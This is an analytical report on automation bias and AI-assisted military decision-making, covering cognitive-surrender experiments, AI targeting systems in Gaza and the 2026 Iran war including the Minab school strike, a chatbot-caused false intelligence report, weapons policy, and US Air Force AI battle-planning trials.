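People followed wrong advice much more often in three experiments at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton business school. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave participants seven questions designed to tempt them into a quick wrong answer. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people think at first that it costs 10.

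Some participants could consult ChatGPT while answering. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer in some trials and the tempting wrong one in others, each with a short explanation. In the first experiment, participants consulted it in just over half the trials. When they consulted it and its answer was wrong, they gave that answer 79.8% of the time.

People without the chatbot got 45.8% of the questions right. Those with access to it got 71.0% right when its answers were correct and 31.5% when they were wrong. People did worse with wrong advice than with none, which is good evidence of over-reliance. Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

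Shaw and Nave use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting a machine's answer without examining it. They distinguish it from deliberately handing part of a task to a tool, as with a calculator. The 79.8% overstates the harm because the chatbot's wrong answers were the ones that people tend to reach unaided, so some participants would have answered 10 cents anyway. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure. The experiments did not show that users relied on the AI "even when they know it's wrong", as Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* reported. The researchers had hidden the planted errors, and participants' confidence suggests that many did not notice them.

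In the second experiment, some participants had 30 seconds per question and others had no limit. The time limit reduced unaided accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%, but it did not reliably change how often people followed the chatbot's wrong answers, which was 72.3% of the time with the limit and 74.6% without it.

A pooled analysis of all three experiments seems to contradict this. *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI* (Gupta, 2026), an opinion article about military targeting, cites the analysis for the claim that a 30-second limit roughly tripled the odds of deferring to a faulty AI rather than overriding it. The odds ratio was 3.19 (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 9.88), so the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to a nearly tenfold increase in the odds.

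The ratio appears to compare people who followed the wrong answer with people who overruled it and got the question right. In trials where people consulted a faulty chatbot, time pressure cut the share of these successful corrections from about 18% to 6%. The share in which people overruled the chatbot but still got the question wrong rose from about 6% to 14%. By subtraction, the share in which they followed the wrong answer rose only from about 76% to 80%. The odds tripled mainly because hurried people who overruled the chatbot more often failed to find the right answer themselves. An officer with seconds to decide might likewise doubt a recommendation and still choose the wrong target.

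The third experiment is the most useful for designing training. Some participants earned 20 cents and entry to a lottery for each right answer, and were told immediately whether each answer was correct. They overruled the chatbot's wrong answers 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the others. They also followed its right answers slightly more often, so they had become better at telling good advice from bad. Shaw and Nave assigned people to the two groups at random, which makes this much stronger evidence of cause than the comparison between cadets and the public. They did not test the money and the feedback separately, so either could have produced the improvement.

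Unaided accuracy also rose, from 42.4% to 64.2%. People with no military education who tried harder or learned from feedback did better alone and resisted bad advice more, much as the cadets did. This makes effort a more plausible explanation for at least part of the cadets' advantage.

Officers seldom get such feedback in war. An officer who approves a strike may not learn for weeks, if ever, what was in the building. Armed forces could imitate the experiment in exercises by planting wrong recommendations and telling operators afterwards which ones they had accepted. They would also need to monitor real operations, but a former senior military official told Defense One that, given the pace of deployment, "maybe that hasn't been put in place".

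### Why the two sets of results differ

Much of the gap between 3.9% and 79.8% arises because the two figures count different things. The 3.9% is a share of all the easier trials with AI advice, and the advice was right in half of them. The 79.8% is a share of the trials in which people chose to ask for help and got a wrong answer, and it includes people who would have made the same mistake alone.

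A fairer comparison is the share of right answers that wrong advice spoiled. In the first Wharton experiment, accuracy fell by 14.3 percentage points from 45.8%, so wrong advice spoiled about 31% of the answers that people would otherwise have got right. The rough estimates for the aircraft task were 35% for the public and 10% for cadets. On this measure, the Wharton participants behaved much like the public, while wrong advice misled the cadets far less. The aircraft estimates depend on practice scores, so the similarity between the Wharton participants and the public could be partly luck.

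People also had different opportunities to think in the two experiments. Everyone in the aircraft task had to commit to an answer before seeing any advice, so following wrong advice meant reversing a decision they had just made. Wharton participants could ask the chatbot before forming a view. The chatbot gave reasons with its answer, while the aircraft adviser gave only a label and a description of its testing. In the easier aircraft trials, people could check the advice by looking at a wing, whereas Wharton participants had to solve the problem themselves to check the chatbot's answer.

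Military software can resemble either experiment. An officer reviewing a building that software has marked can check it by eye, as the cadets could, but sees the software's label first, like someone who asks a chatbot before thinking. A headquarters could adopt the cadets' procedure by hiding the label until the officer has recorded a judgement. Neither study tested whether judging before seeing the machine's answer makes a difference by itself, but that would be easy to test. The procedure would take only seconds for a single image, but for a battle plan the staff would have to write their own plan first, which would use up most of the time the software is supposed to save.

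## AI-assisted targeting in Gaza and in the 2026 war with Iran

Cadets in the West Point experiment judged one picture at a time, but an air strike depends on a series of judgements that different people may make years apart. Software now helps with most of them. Intelligence officers and officials have told journalists that staff reviewing targets in Gaza and Iran checked the software's output too little. These accounts are harder to test than the inquiries into Patriot and the Vincennes, because neither Israel nor the United States has published its records of how staff reviewed targets.

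### From data to strike

Suppose a military database lists a building as a barracks. An analyst, or a program that searches images and intercepted signals, identifies it as a possible target. Other staff should confirm that the building is still a barracks, that it is not on the list of protected sites, and that destroying it would serve the campaign. Planners choose a weapon and estimate how many civilians the strike might kill. A commander, often with a lawyer's advice, decides whether to approve the strike. If the commander approves it, a ship or aircraft crew carries it out.

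Each of these people can stop the strike, but they have different information. The analyst can ask for new images. The commander sees a summary and may refuse because too many civilians live nearby, but the summary would seldom show that the barracks had become a clinic. A crew that fires a cruise missile may have little more than coordinates. The best chance of catching a false label is therefore early on, in the work where software saves the most labour.

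Extra approvals help only if the reviewers use separate evidence. If three reviewers each miss a wrong label 10% of the time and each looks at different evidence, all three will miss it about once in 1,000 cases. If they all read the same database entry, they will tend to make the same mistake, and all three may miss the wrong label in close to one in 10 cases.

### Gospel and Lavender

Israel went to war in Gaza after Hamas broke through the heavily automated border barrier on 7 October 2023. One of the programs its military used, Gospel, recommends buildings and other structures as targets. The military confirmed this in November 2023 and said that an analyst compares Gospel's recommendations with their own identification.

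Aviv Kochavi, who led the Israeli military until January 2023, said in a 2023 interview that intelligence staff had once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza. During the 11-day war of 2021, he said, the Gospel software produced 100 a day, and the military attacked half of them. Kochavi was describing a project of his own command, and he did not say how many of the targets were valid.

Most of the public information about Lavender, a program that reportedly marks people as suspected militants, comes from Yuval Abraham's *Lavender* (2024), an investigation for the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call. Six intelligence officers told Abraham anonymously that the program gave people in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be militants. The score drew on signs such as sharing a chat group with a known militant or often changing phones. At one stage the program had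 reportedly marked as many as 37,000 people.

According to these officers, staff checked a sample of several hundred names about two weeks into the war and found that Lavender was about 90% accurate. The military then let officers act on Lavender's list without examining the intelligence behind each name. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. This check could catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a male civilian.

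An error rate of 10% among 37,000 people would mean 3,700 wrongly marked, but the rate is uncertain. If the sample contained 300 names, sampling error alone could put the true rate anywhere from about 7% to 13%. Officers also told Abraham that the definition of a militant was sometimes broadened, and that police and civil defence workers then appeared among the names. A sample drawn under one definition could not establish the error rate under a broader one.

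The Israeli military rejected this account. It said that it used no AI system to identify militants or predict who was one, that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. A database that scores people could fit either description, so part of the dispute is over words. Whether analysts had to examine the underlying intelligence is a factual question, but the military has released no review records that would settle it. The Guardian published the same officers' testimony, which makes it more likely that the officers exist and said these things, but does not independently confirm their claims.

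### The casualties commanders accepted

Abraham's sources also said that commanders allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant, and sometimes more than 100 in a strike on a senior one. In December 2024 a New York Times investigation, *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians*, described an order issued on the first day of the war that let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian deaths in a strike. In earlier wars in Gaza, officers had approved many strikes only if they expected no civilian deaths, and the limit had rarely reached 10. The military acknowledged changing its rules after 7 October and said it had acted lawfully.

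These limits probably affected the potential harm of each strike more than Lavender's errors did. If 100 strikes on supposed junior militants each had a limit of 20 civilian deaths, and 10 of the names were wrong, an error-free program would prevent those 10 strikes and save up to 210 people, including the 10 misidentified men. Keeping the flawed program but reducing the limit to five would save up to 1,500. Actual deaths would be lower if some strikes killed fewer civilians than the limit allowed.

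The software still affected the total, because the limit applies to each strike and a list of 37,000 names allowed commanders to order far more strikes than a list of a few hundred would have. A loose limit therefore raises the total more when the list is long.

If an officer spent 20 seconds on a name because his superiors had decided that the list was good enough, he was following policy. Automation bias, by contrast, is a mistake by someone who could have judged differently. Training may reduce it, but would not help where commanders order operators to accept the machine's answer. In those cases the commander has to change the order and is the person to hold responsible. Commanders may also rely too much on the system, for example by trusting a 90% figure in conditions that the sample did not cover.

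### Maven in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to help pick targets and that humans approved the strikes, according to *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School* from the news aggregator Particle.news. Human approval alone is a weak assurance, since a person also approved the Patriot launch that destroyed the Tornado.

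The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports further details from Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, who spoke at a conference held by Palantir, the maker of Maven. He said Maven combined data into a single picture of the battlefield, identified the unit best placed to strike each target, and generated courses of action, including the direction of attack and the munitions to use. Staff who accepted all of its output would have relied on one system for where the target was, who should strike it and how.

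Officials have not said how many people the software replaced in this war. The 18th Airborne Corps' comparison of 20 people with 2,000 comes from earlier exercises, so it cannot show how Central Command staffed its review of Iranian targets. People familiar with a Pentagon inquiry told Bloomberg News that much of the work of preparing target lists took minutes with Maven, compared with hours for staff in earlier conflicts, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

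US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. The count reached 13,000 within weeks, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), citing an article in The Atlantic. The Pentagon reported the campaign mainly through such numbers. It also stopped supporting visits by members of Congress to the region unless Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth personally approved them, and Senator Chris Murphy could not see the headquarters in Qatar. Outsiders therefore do not know how many of the targets hit had been labelled correctly by staff.

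Older figures suggest that Maven's output needed checking. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which the software identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, the software's accuracy fell below 30%. The software has changed since then, and these figures measure how well it recognised objects in images. They are of little use for judging whether a clearly visible building is still a military one, which was the question at Minab.

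### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. KEYT reports that Iranian state media gave a higher toll of 168 children and 14 adults.

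President Trump blamed Iran on 7 March. The next day, the research group Bellingcat said it had authenticated a video of a Tomahawk striking beside the school. ProPublica points out that the United States is the only party to the war known to have these missiles. By 11 March, The New York Times (2026) was reporting preliminary findings by military investigators that the United States was responsible and that outdated targeting data may have led to the mistake.

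The school stood on land that was once part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's military. Satellite images show that separate entrances appeared between mid-2015 and early 2016 and that a play area was visible by 2017, according to a Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Images from 2018 show brightly painted walls and a football field, according to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*. The main US targeting database still listed the site as a Guard Corps facility in 2026.

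Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports that a US intelligence analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Staff reviewed the building again in later years without updating the targeting database. "Outdated intelligence" therefore describes the database entry fairly but is an incomplete explanation, because US intelligence held newer information that targeting staff did not receive.

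Targeting staff reportedly used satellite images about seven years old in which the school did not appear, but images from 2019 should have shown its walls, entrances and football field. Either the images were older than reported, they were unclear, or staff did not recognise the school in them. In the last case, newer images would not necessarily have prevented the strike.

A United Nations fact-finding mission gave a partly different account in September. It said the United States had intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site and failed to verify it adequately, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. It called the conduct reckless, a graver finding than negligence, because US forces knew of a substantial risk of hitting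 a civilian object. If a report about a commander prompted the attack, the old database entry may have mattered mainly because it made that report believable. In both accounts, the military struck without confirming what the building was.

The US government had still not named a cause by 22 November, 72news.ru reported. Investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April, and an official speaking to CNN attributed the later delay to a need to examine failures going back years, KEYT reports. By June the United States had said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a Guard Corps base, according to Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian casualties. In October Hegseth's advisers were planning to hold the report until after the November elections, while the Pentagon said that the investigation was continuing.

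### Whether Maven contributed

Bloomberg's September account of the Pentagon's inquiry drew on more than two dozen current and former officials. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that some Central Command personnel had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or contradictory intelligence. Maven gave no such warning about the school. The officials also blamed cuts to the staff who work to prevent civilian deaths, and the order to open with an overwhelming assault, which left less time to finalise targets.

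No public evidence shows that Maven malfunctioned or that it chose the school. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". People familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is responsible for data quality, but said that users can come to expect more of a system than its contract covers. If that happened at Central Command, each party may have assumed that someone else was checking the age of the intelligence.

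No one has said publicly whether the data fed into Maven included the analyst's 2019 note. If it did, the software held evidence against striking the target and did not flag it. If it did not, a reviewer could not have found the note in Maven but could still have checked recent commercial images.

The reported mistake resembles an error of omission. The available reports do not establish what information the reviewers could see, so it is unclear whether this was automation bias in the strict sense that Jovchevski and colleagues propose. The reports do suggest that the organisation over-relied on Maven, because it depended on the system for a check that Maven's maker says was not part of the system's function.

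Others blamed people from the start. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, published in March, said the early speculation about AI was wrong. This contradicts Bloomberg's account less than it seems, because people are also at fault when they rely on software for a check it does not perform. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on targeting, told The Intercept (2026) that the strike was a "failure in fundamental targeting doctrine and standards".

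*Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) discusses Minab alongside earlier US errors, including the 2015 attack on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people. The closest precedent is from 1999, when US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after planners mistook it for a Yugoslav military supply agency. CIA director George Tenet told Congress that none of the databases used to check the target held the embassy's correct location. An outdated database can therefore cause such a strike without any AI. To show that Maven made such a strike more likely, investigators would need to compare the rate of mistaken targets with and without it, or find that staff had dropped a check because they thought Maven performed it.

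Bloomberg's account points towards the second possibility. The officials said that no member of a civilian-harm team reviewed the site. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, citing ProPublica, reports that Central Command had cut its team from ten people to one before the war and brought back only a handful. These teams map where civilians are and look for less dangerous ways to strike, so a reviewer from one would have had reason to ask what the building was now used for.

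### Minutes per target

The faster a force strikes, the less time its staff can spend on each target unless it adds reviewers. The table assumes that each reviewer spends a full 12-hour shift reviewing targets and reviews each one alone. The slower rate, 429 targets a day, is the average for the first two weeks of the war, when US forces said they struck 6,000 targets. The 6,000 figure comes from doc.surf, which copies a Wikipedia article. Central Command has not disclosed how many reviewers it had, so the staff numbers are illustrative.

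| Reviewers | 1,000 targets a day | 429 targets a day |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14.4 minutes each | 33.6 minutes each |
| 10 | 7.2 minutes each | 16.8 minutes each |
| 1 | 43 seconds each | 101 seconds each |

Suppose a proper check of a building takes 45 minutes, enough to find recent images, compare them with the database and search for a school or clinic at the address. Twenty reviewers could check 320 of the 1,000 targets in a day. If 10 of the 1,000 buildings had become civilian and the reviewers checked targets at random, they would miss about seven of the 10. Tired or hurried reviewers would probably do worse, as hurried people did in the Wharton experiments.

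Much of the first day's target list must have existed before the war, so staff had more than a day to review it. Over ten days, the same 20 reviewers would have had 144 minutes per target, more than enough for the 45-minute check. The officials said the order for a massive assault shortened the preparation but did not say by how much. Without that number, nobody can tell whether the pace made checking impossible or commanders gave it a low priority.

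Reviewers reportedly spent 20 seconds on each name Lavender produced. Twenty reviewers working 12-hour shifts for 60 days could have given each of 37,000 names about 23 minutes. A strike may have to happen quickly once a man comes home, but staff can establish who he is beforehand. Unless Israel had very few people for the task, a shortage of time does not explain a 20-second review, which looks more like a decision that further checking was not worth the effort.

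Automation could have left more time for checking targets in both wars. If software cuts the preparation of a target from an hour to five minutes, the 55 minutes saved are enough for the 45-minute check. But a commander can instead use them to prepare eleven more targets. Semafor's article warns that greater volume could produce deadly errors on a large scale, which can happen even if accuracy stays the same. If 1% of targets are wrong, 1,000 strikes include 10 mistakes and 13,000 include 130.

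Software can also help reviewers choose which targets to check. If only 300 of the 1,000 targets rested on images more than two years old, 20 reviewers could check all 300 in a day. After Minab, Palantir added tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and a person familiar with the tools told Bloomberg that they had already found some anomalies. According to The Decoder, targeting experts have suggested automatically comparing targets with public services such as Google Maps. Such a check might well have caught the school, but it would also give staff one more automated warning to rely on, and it would not flag a site missing from the public map.

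### A false report about a Chinese ship

A near miss during the same war is clearer evidence of a wrong AI output passing through a chain of people. An analyst at US Special Operations Command Pacific used a chatbot to examine intelligence about a Chinese ship, and the chatbot wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI to turn this conclusion into a standard intelligence report, which officials treated like any other. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* describes the incident, citing a CNN investigation.

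Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and aircraft were already in the air, when officials looked more closely at the report and found that AI had helped produce it. One source told CNN that it "almost started a war", a phrase Ynet used in the headline of *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026). CNN could not establish what the cargo was or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions. The story relies on unnamed sources, though four of them described the move to intercept the ship.

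In this incident the chatbot introduced the error, whereas at Minab the database entry was wrong before Maven processed it. The report's standard format hid the source of the error, and an officer who did not know that a chatbot had been involved could not weigh its reliability. Requiring every report to state which conclusions came from AI would take little effort and would address this problem directly. The incident also supports the case for human review, because people stopped the operation, though only at the last stage.

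### Rules for weapons and rules for advice

The main US policy on autonomy in weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. A semi-autonomous weapon, which engages only targets that an operator has selected, does not need that approval.

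Maven fits neither definition because it advises people and does not engage targets itself. The directive therefore applies to a guided missile such as the Tomahawk, but not to separate software that helps staff decide where to send it. Critics call this a gap. They argue that a person who approves hundreds of recommendations a day may add very little judgement, so the software, person and missile together work much like an autonomous weapon without having passed the review that one would need.

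One argument for leaving the directive as it is is that a rule on decision support broad enough to include Maven might also cover maps, databases and weather forecasts. Another is that the law of war already requires whoever plans or approves an attack to take feasible steps to verify the target, whatever tools they use. The UN mission judged Minab by that kind of standard without needing a rule about AI. But the duty to verify does not specify how accurate the software must be, or how many targets one person can review in a shift. Requiring only "feasible" steps is also a weak limit if a commander can set a pace that makes checking impossible. A narrower rule could cover only software that nominates or ranks targets, and require testing and a minimum review time.

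The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and dozens of states have endorsed, covers decision support but is not legally binding. It says that states should train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits, make judgements that fit the context and "mitigate the risk of automation bias". Its clause on automation bias relies on training. That can help an operator who trusts a label too much, but it would do little about an order to accept the list or a team cut from ten people to one.

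In January 2026 Hegseth announced an AI strategy meant to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers" to adoption. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office overseeing the military's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its 10 authorised posts by February, according to a study by Congress's auditors. A source familiar with military policy told CNN there was "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop would prevent civilian deaths.

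Congress has focused on finding out what happened in Minab. Drafts of the annual defence bill in both chambers would require the Pentagon to hand over its report. The House version sets a deadline of 30 days after the report is complete, so the clock would not start while the Pentagon says its investigation is ongoing.

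## The US Air Force's experiments with machine-written battle plans

The strongest published evidence that software can write good battle plans comes from three US Air Force experiments in Las Vegas in 2025. In the last one, the Air Force judged 97% of the best program's plans workable, compared with 48% of the plans that military personnel wrote. The experiments showed that software can quickly produce plans that fit stated constraints, but the published results do not indicate how well those plans would work against an enemy who had seen similar ones.

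### How the experiments worked

The Air Force calls this series of experiments the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Software developers had about two weeks to write tools for air battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during a fight. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces*, the Air Force had divided command into 52 kinds of decision, including 13 in battle management. Each experiment in 2025 covered one of those 13 decisions.

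| | DASH-1, April | DASH-2, July | DASH-3, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | US and Canadian personnel, five software teams | US personnel, seven software teams | US, Canadian and British personnel, seven software teams |
| Decision | What to do about an object, from attacking it to rescuing it | Which weapon to use on a target | Which course of action to follow |
| Published speed | Decisions seven times faster | Recommendations in under 10 seconds | Plans in under a minute, against about 19 minutes for people |
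| Published quality | Errors on par with people's | Accuracy on par with people's | 97% of the best program's plans viable and tactically valid, against 48% of people's |

In DASH-1, battle managers worked through a simulated battle with their usual tools and then a similar one with the new software. In the official account, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, Henley (2025) reports that the software produced three times as many valid solutions as people did. But the crews always used the software second, so practice may explain some of the gain in speed. The organisers could have checked this by giving half the crews the software first.

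### Ten plans in eight seconds

Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that in DASH-2, two companies' programs each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, and that the software as a whole offered 30 times as many options as crews working alone. Major General Robert Claude, who helped to run the series, told reporters that the software wrote ten courses of action in roughly eight seconds, while human staff took about 16 minutes to write three. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates this as a 400-fold difference. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, Colonel John Ohlund, another organiser, put the gain at sixteen-fold, though the two officers were probably timing different things.

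The eight seconds cover only the computer's work. If an officer spent one minute checking each of the ten plans, the process would take a little over ten minutes, which is still faster than 16 minutes but far less than 400 times faster. Nobody could check 6,000 solutions in an hour, since that would leave 0.6 seconds for each. A crew would have to rely on the software's ranking and look only at the first few.

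Some of the plans would not have worked. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude gives the example of a plan that used an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather. Breaking Defense points out that such subtle errors are harder to catch than absurd ones and take more expertise to correct. A program that does not account for cloud is also likely to make the same mistake in all ten of its plans, so comparing the plans with one another would not reveal it.

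People also make mistakes, so Claude's account is compatible with the official finding that the software was about as accurate as they were. But the software makes more errors in total. One company's recommendations were valid about 70% of the time, and officials said a single change to its algorithm would have raised this above 90%. At 70%, if a program offered 300 options for a problem, 90 would be invalid. Claude blamed the two-week deadline and said developers would need longer to build a system for real use.

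### 97% against 48%

DASH-3 required fuller plans, including the tankers, jammers and other support an attack needs. The problems ranged from planning an air strike to protecting a Navy vessel that had broken down and was drifting. In *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley gives the scores of 97% and 48% but does not define "viable" or "tactically valid", or say how many plans the Air Force scored.

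Chance is unlikely to explain a gap this wide. If the percentages are simple counts, the Air Force must have scored at least 21 human plans and 29 from the best program, because no smaller totals give 48% and 97% after rounding. Even with so few plans, the 95% confidence intervals would not overlap, at roughly 28% to 68% for people and 83% to 99% for the program.

The comparison still favours the software, because it sets the best of several programs against the overall human score. Henley gives no figure for the other programs or for the best human team. Ohlund himself listed further reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The organisers deliberately put participants under stress and chose problems outside their normal training. Most participants knew air operations but also had to plan for sea, space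 and electronic warfare, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training. People and programs received the same 20 or so pages of briefing documents, but people forgot or misremembered details under pressure.

The company behind the winning program had also put all the data into a consistent form, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance so that the software could use it. In a war, someone would have to repeat this work whenever the data changed. Ohlund said none of the six companies' tools was ready for operations.

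The result still has some value despite these caveats. Tired, inexperienced staff also face problems in war that they have not trained for, and a tool that stores the range of every missile would be useful to them. An experienced staff working on a familiar problem would presumably score well above 48%, but DASH-3 did not test one.

DASH-3 also did not show that developers had fixed the weakness that Claude described. The simulation could not fully represent weather, so the organisers added it by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. Under these conditions, a program could score 97% and still send infrared weapons into cloud.

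Writing courses of action is only one of the 13 decisions in battle management. If software were right 97% of the time at each decision, with independent and uncorrected errors, only about 67% of plans would contain no mistakes. In May 2026 the Air Force linked programs for three of the decisions. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) quotes a captain whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task and completed five or six with the tool. The article gives no accuracy figure, and Ohlund said the data analysis was "ongoing", according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management*.

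The Air Force's accounts of the experiments do not include how often crews accepted a bad plan, which would be the most useful measure of over-reliance. The Air Force does report that trust grew. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen began DASH-3 as a sceptic and came to trust the software, though she described some of its plans as "about 80% solutions". Her trust was justified if she and her colleagues could reliably find the missing 20%. An experiment could measure this by planting faulty plans among the good ones, as the West Point researchers did with aircraft labels.

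### Viable plans and surprising plans

A plan is viable if the force has enough fuel, weapons and time to carry it out. An evaluator can judge this from the plan and a table of weapons data, but can't tell from these alone whether the plan would surprise the enemy, because that depends on what the enemy expects and has prepared for.

Ohlund gave the example of a bomber that can reach its target from several directions. Suppose there are two, and the enemy has enough air defences to guard one of them. The bomber's chances of success are:

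| | Enemy guards the north | Enemy guards the south |
|---|---|---|
| Bomber attacks from the north | 30% | 80% |
| Bomber attacks from the south | 70% | 20% |

Both plans are viable. A program designed on the assumption that the enemy is equally likely to guard either side would recommend the north, which succeeds 55% of the time on average, against 45% for the south. But if it always recommended the north, an enemy who knew this would guard the north, and the attack would succeed only 30% of the time. A commander who tossed a coin would succeed 50% of the time whichever side the enemy guarded. The program's exploitability would therefore be 20 percentage points, but an evaluator who checked only viability would give it a perfect score.

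The 2025 DASH experiments were scored on speed, the number of options, and validity or error rates. Nothing in the published scoring tests a plan against an enemy who has seen similar plans, though this is an inference from official reports that describe the scoring only briefly. DASH-2 had an opposing force, in what one organiser called a "generic red versus blue" scenario, and the situation changed as crews worked, but the reports do not mention an enemy team that studied the software's earlier plans and adjusted to them.

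The best evidence against the inference comes from a later DASH experiment, in July 2026. In Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Ohlund says that the experimentation "focused on game theory" and that the Air Force is moving beyond "simple, reactive scenarios". Game theory deals with choices whose results depend on what others choose, so the organisers may have begun to test plans against an enemy that adapts. However, the release describes no such enemy and gives no scores.

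Software could also make a force less predictable. A crew with hundreds of workable options could choose among the best at random, while a hurried human team may have only three ideas, all of them familiar. One sergeant at DASH-2 told DefenseScoop that when he needs sensors on something, he automatically thinks of a particular reconnaissance aircraft, though a satellite might do the job at less risk. The software suggested options that battle managers would not have thought of. But crews would lose this advantage if they always took the plan at the top of the list, because an enemy with similar software and good intelligence could work out the same list.

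The Air Force could test whether software writes more predictable plans than human staffs do by showing an opposing team last week's plans from both and letting it prepare. If the software's next plans then lost more of their effectiveness than the human ones, the software would have a weakness that its high viability score did not reflect.

### Language models on headquarters staffs

Battle managers work in minutes, while higher headquarters plan campaigns over weeks or months. The evidence on AI in campaign planning is much thinner and less favorable to AI. In *AI Command and Staff*, Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) describe two exercises at the US Army War College in July 2025. Participants used Scale AI's Donovan system, which ran OpenAI's GPT-4o model on a classified network.

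In the first of these incidents, a team in a Pacific wargame asked Donovan for a plan as soon as the rules allowed. The plan looked sound but did not account for limited resources. The players discovered this 30 minutes into the game, but one of them still deferred to the software, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf say the resulting delay nearly made the team lose the game. This is a clear case of automation bias by one person, since the team had already found the flaw. Nobody ran the same game with a team that had no AI, so it is unclear whether the team would have written a better plan on its own.

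The other exercise asked Army strategists in training to respond to a Chinese cyber-attack. The students left Taiwan out of their proposals, and Donovan did not mention it. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that such models cannot reason about unfamiliar problems, but this is a lot to infer from one omission. Neither the scenario nor the students' papers mentioned Taiwan, and the exercise's lead facilitator said that students had been overlooking it since it dropped out of the news. The students also chose a far less aggressive policy than Donovan first recommended, so they were able to reject its advice. Wilcox and Metcalf themselves call their evidence "anecdotal and experiential".

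By contrast, Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that AI helped novice planners work faster and apply doctrine more deeply in a November 2025 exercise at the Army's staff college. That is useful to an inexperienced staff, but opponents study doctrine too, so a plan that follows it more closely may be no harder to anticipate.

Christopher Denzel, a Marine officer who plans for US Forces Japan, has used language models in real planning. In *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not* (2026), he argues that they make it easy to produce an adequate plan while avoiding hard choices. When asked to organise a campaign, a model tends to give every objective similar weight, and the result looks complete. But a commander with too few ships to protect both a port and an airfield needs to know which to give up. A plan that lists both as priorities leaves that decision to whoever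 runs short of ships first.

Denzel admits that staffs wrote balanced, evasive plans long before AI, but complains that software makes them easier to produce and more polished. He also describes a good use for the software. His team had models draft several descriptions of the headquarters' purpose and looked for where each one failed. Every draft distorted at least one of the command's roles, so the planners advised the commander to accept three separate roles and set priorities within each. This is one officer's account of one headquarters, with no comparison group, but the method is easy to copy.

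### Cheaper prediction and the value of judgement

Denzel's experience fits an older argument from economics. *Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2022) treats AI as a cheaper way to make statistical predictions. When an input to a task becomes cheaper, people use more of it, and the other inputs become more valuable. For prediction, the other inputs are good data and judgement, which means deciding what outcomes are worth.

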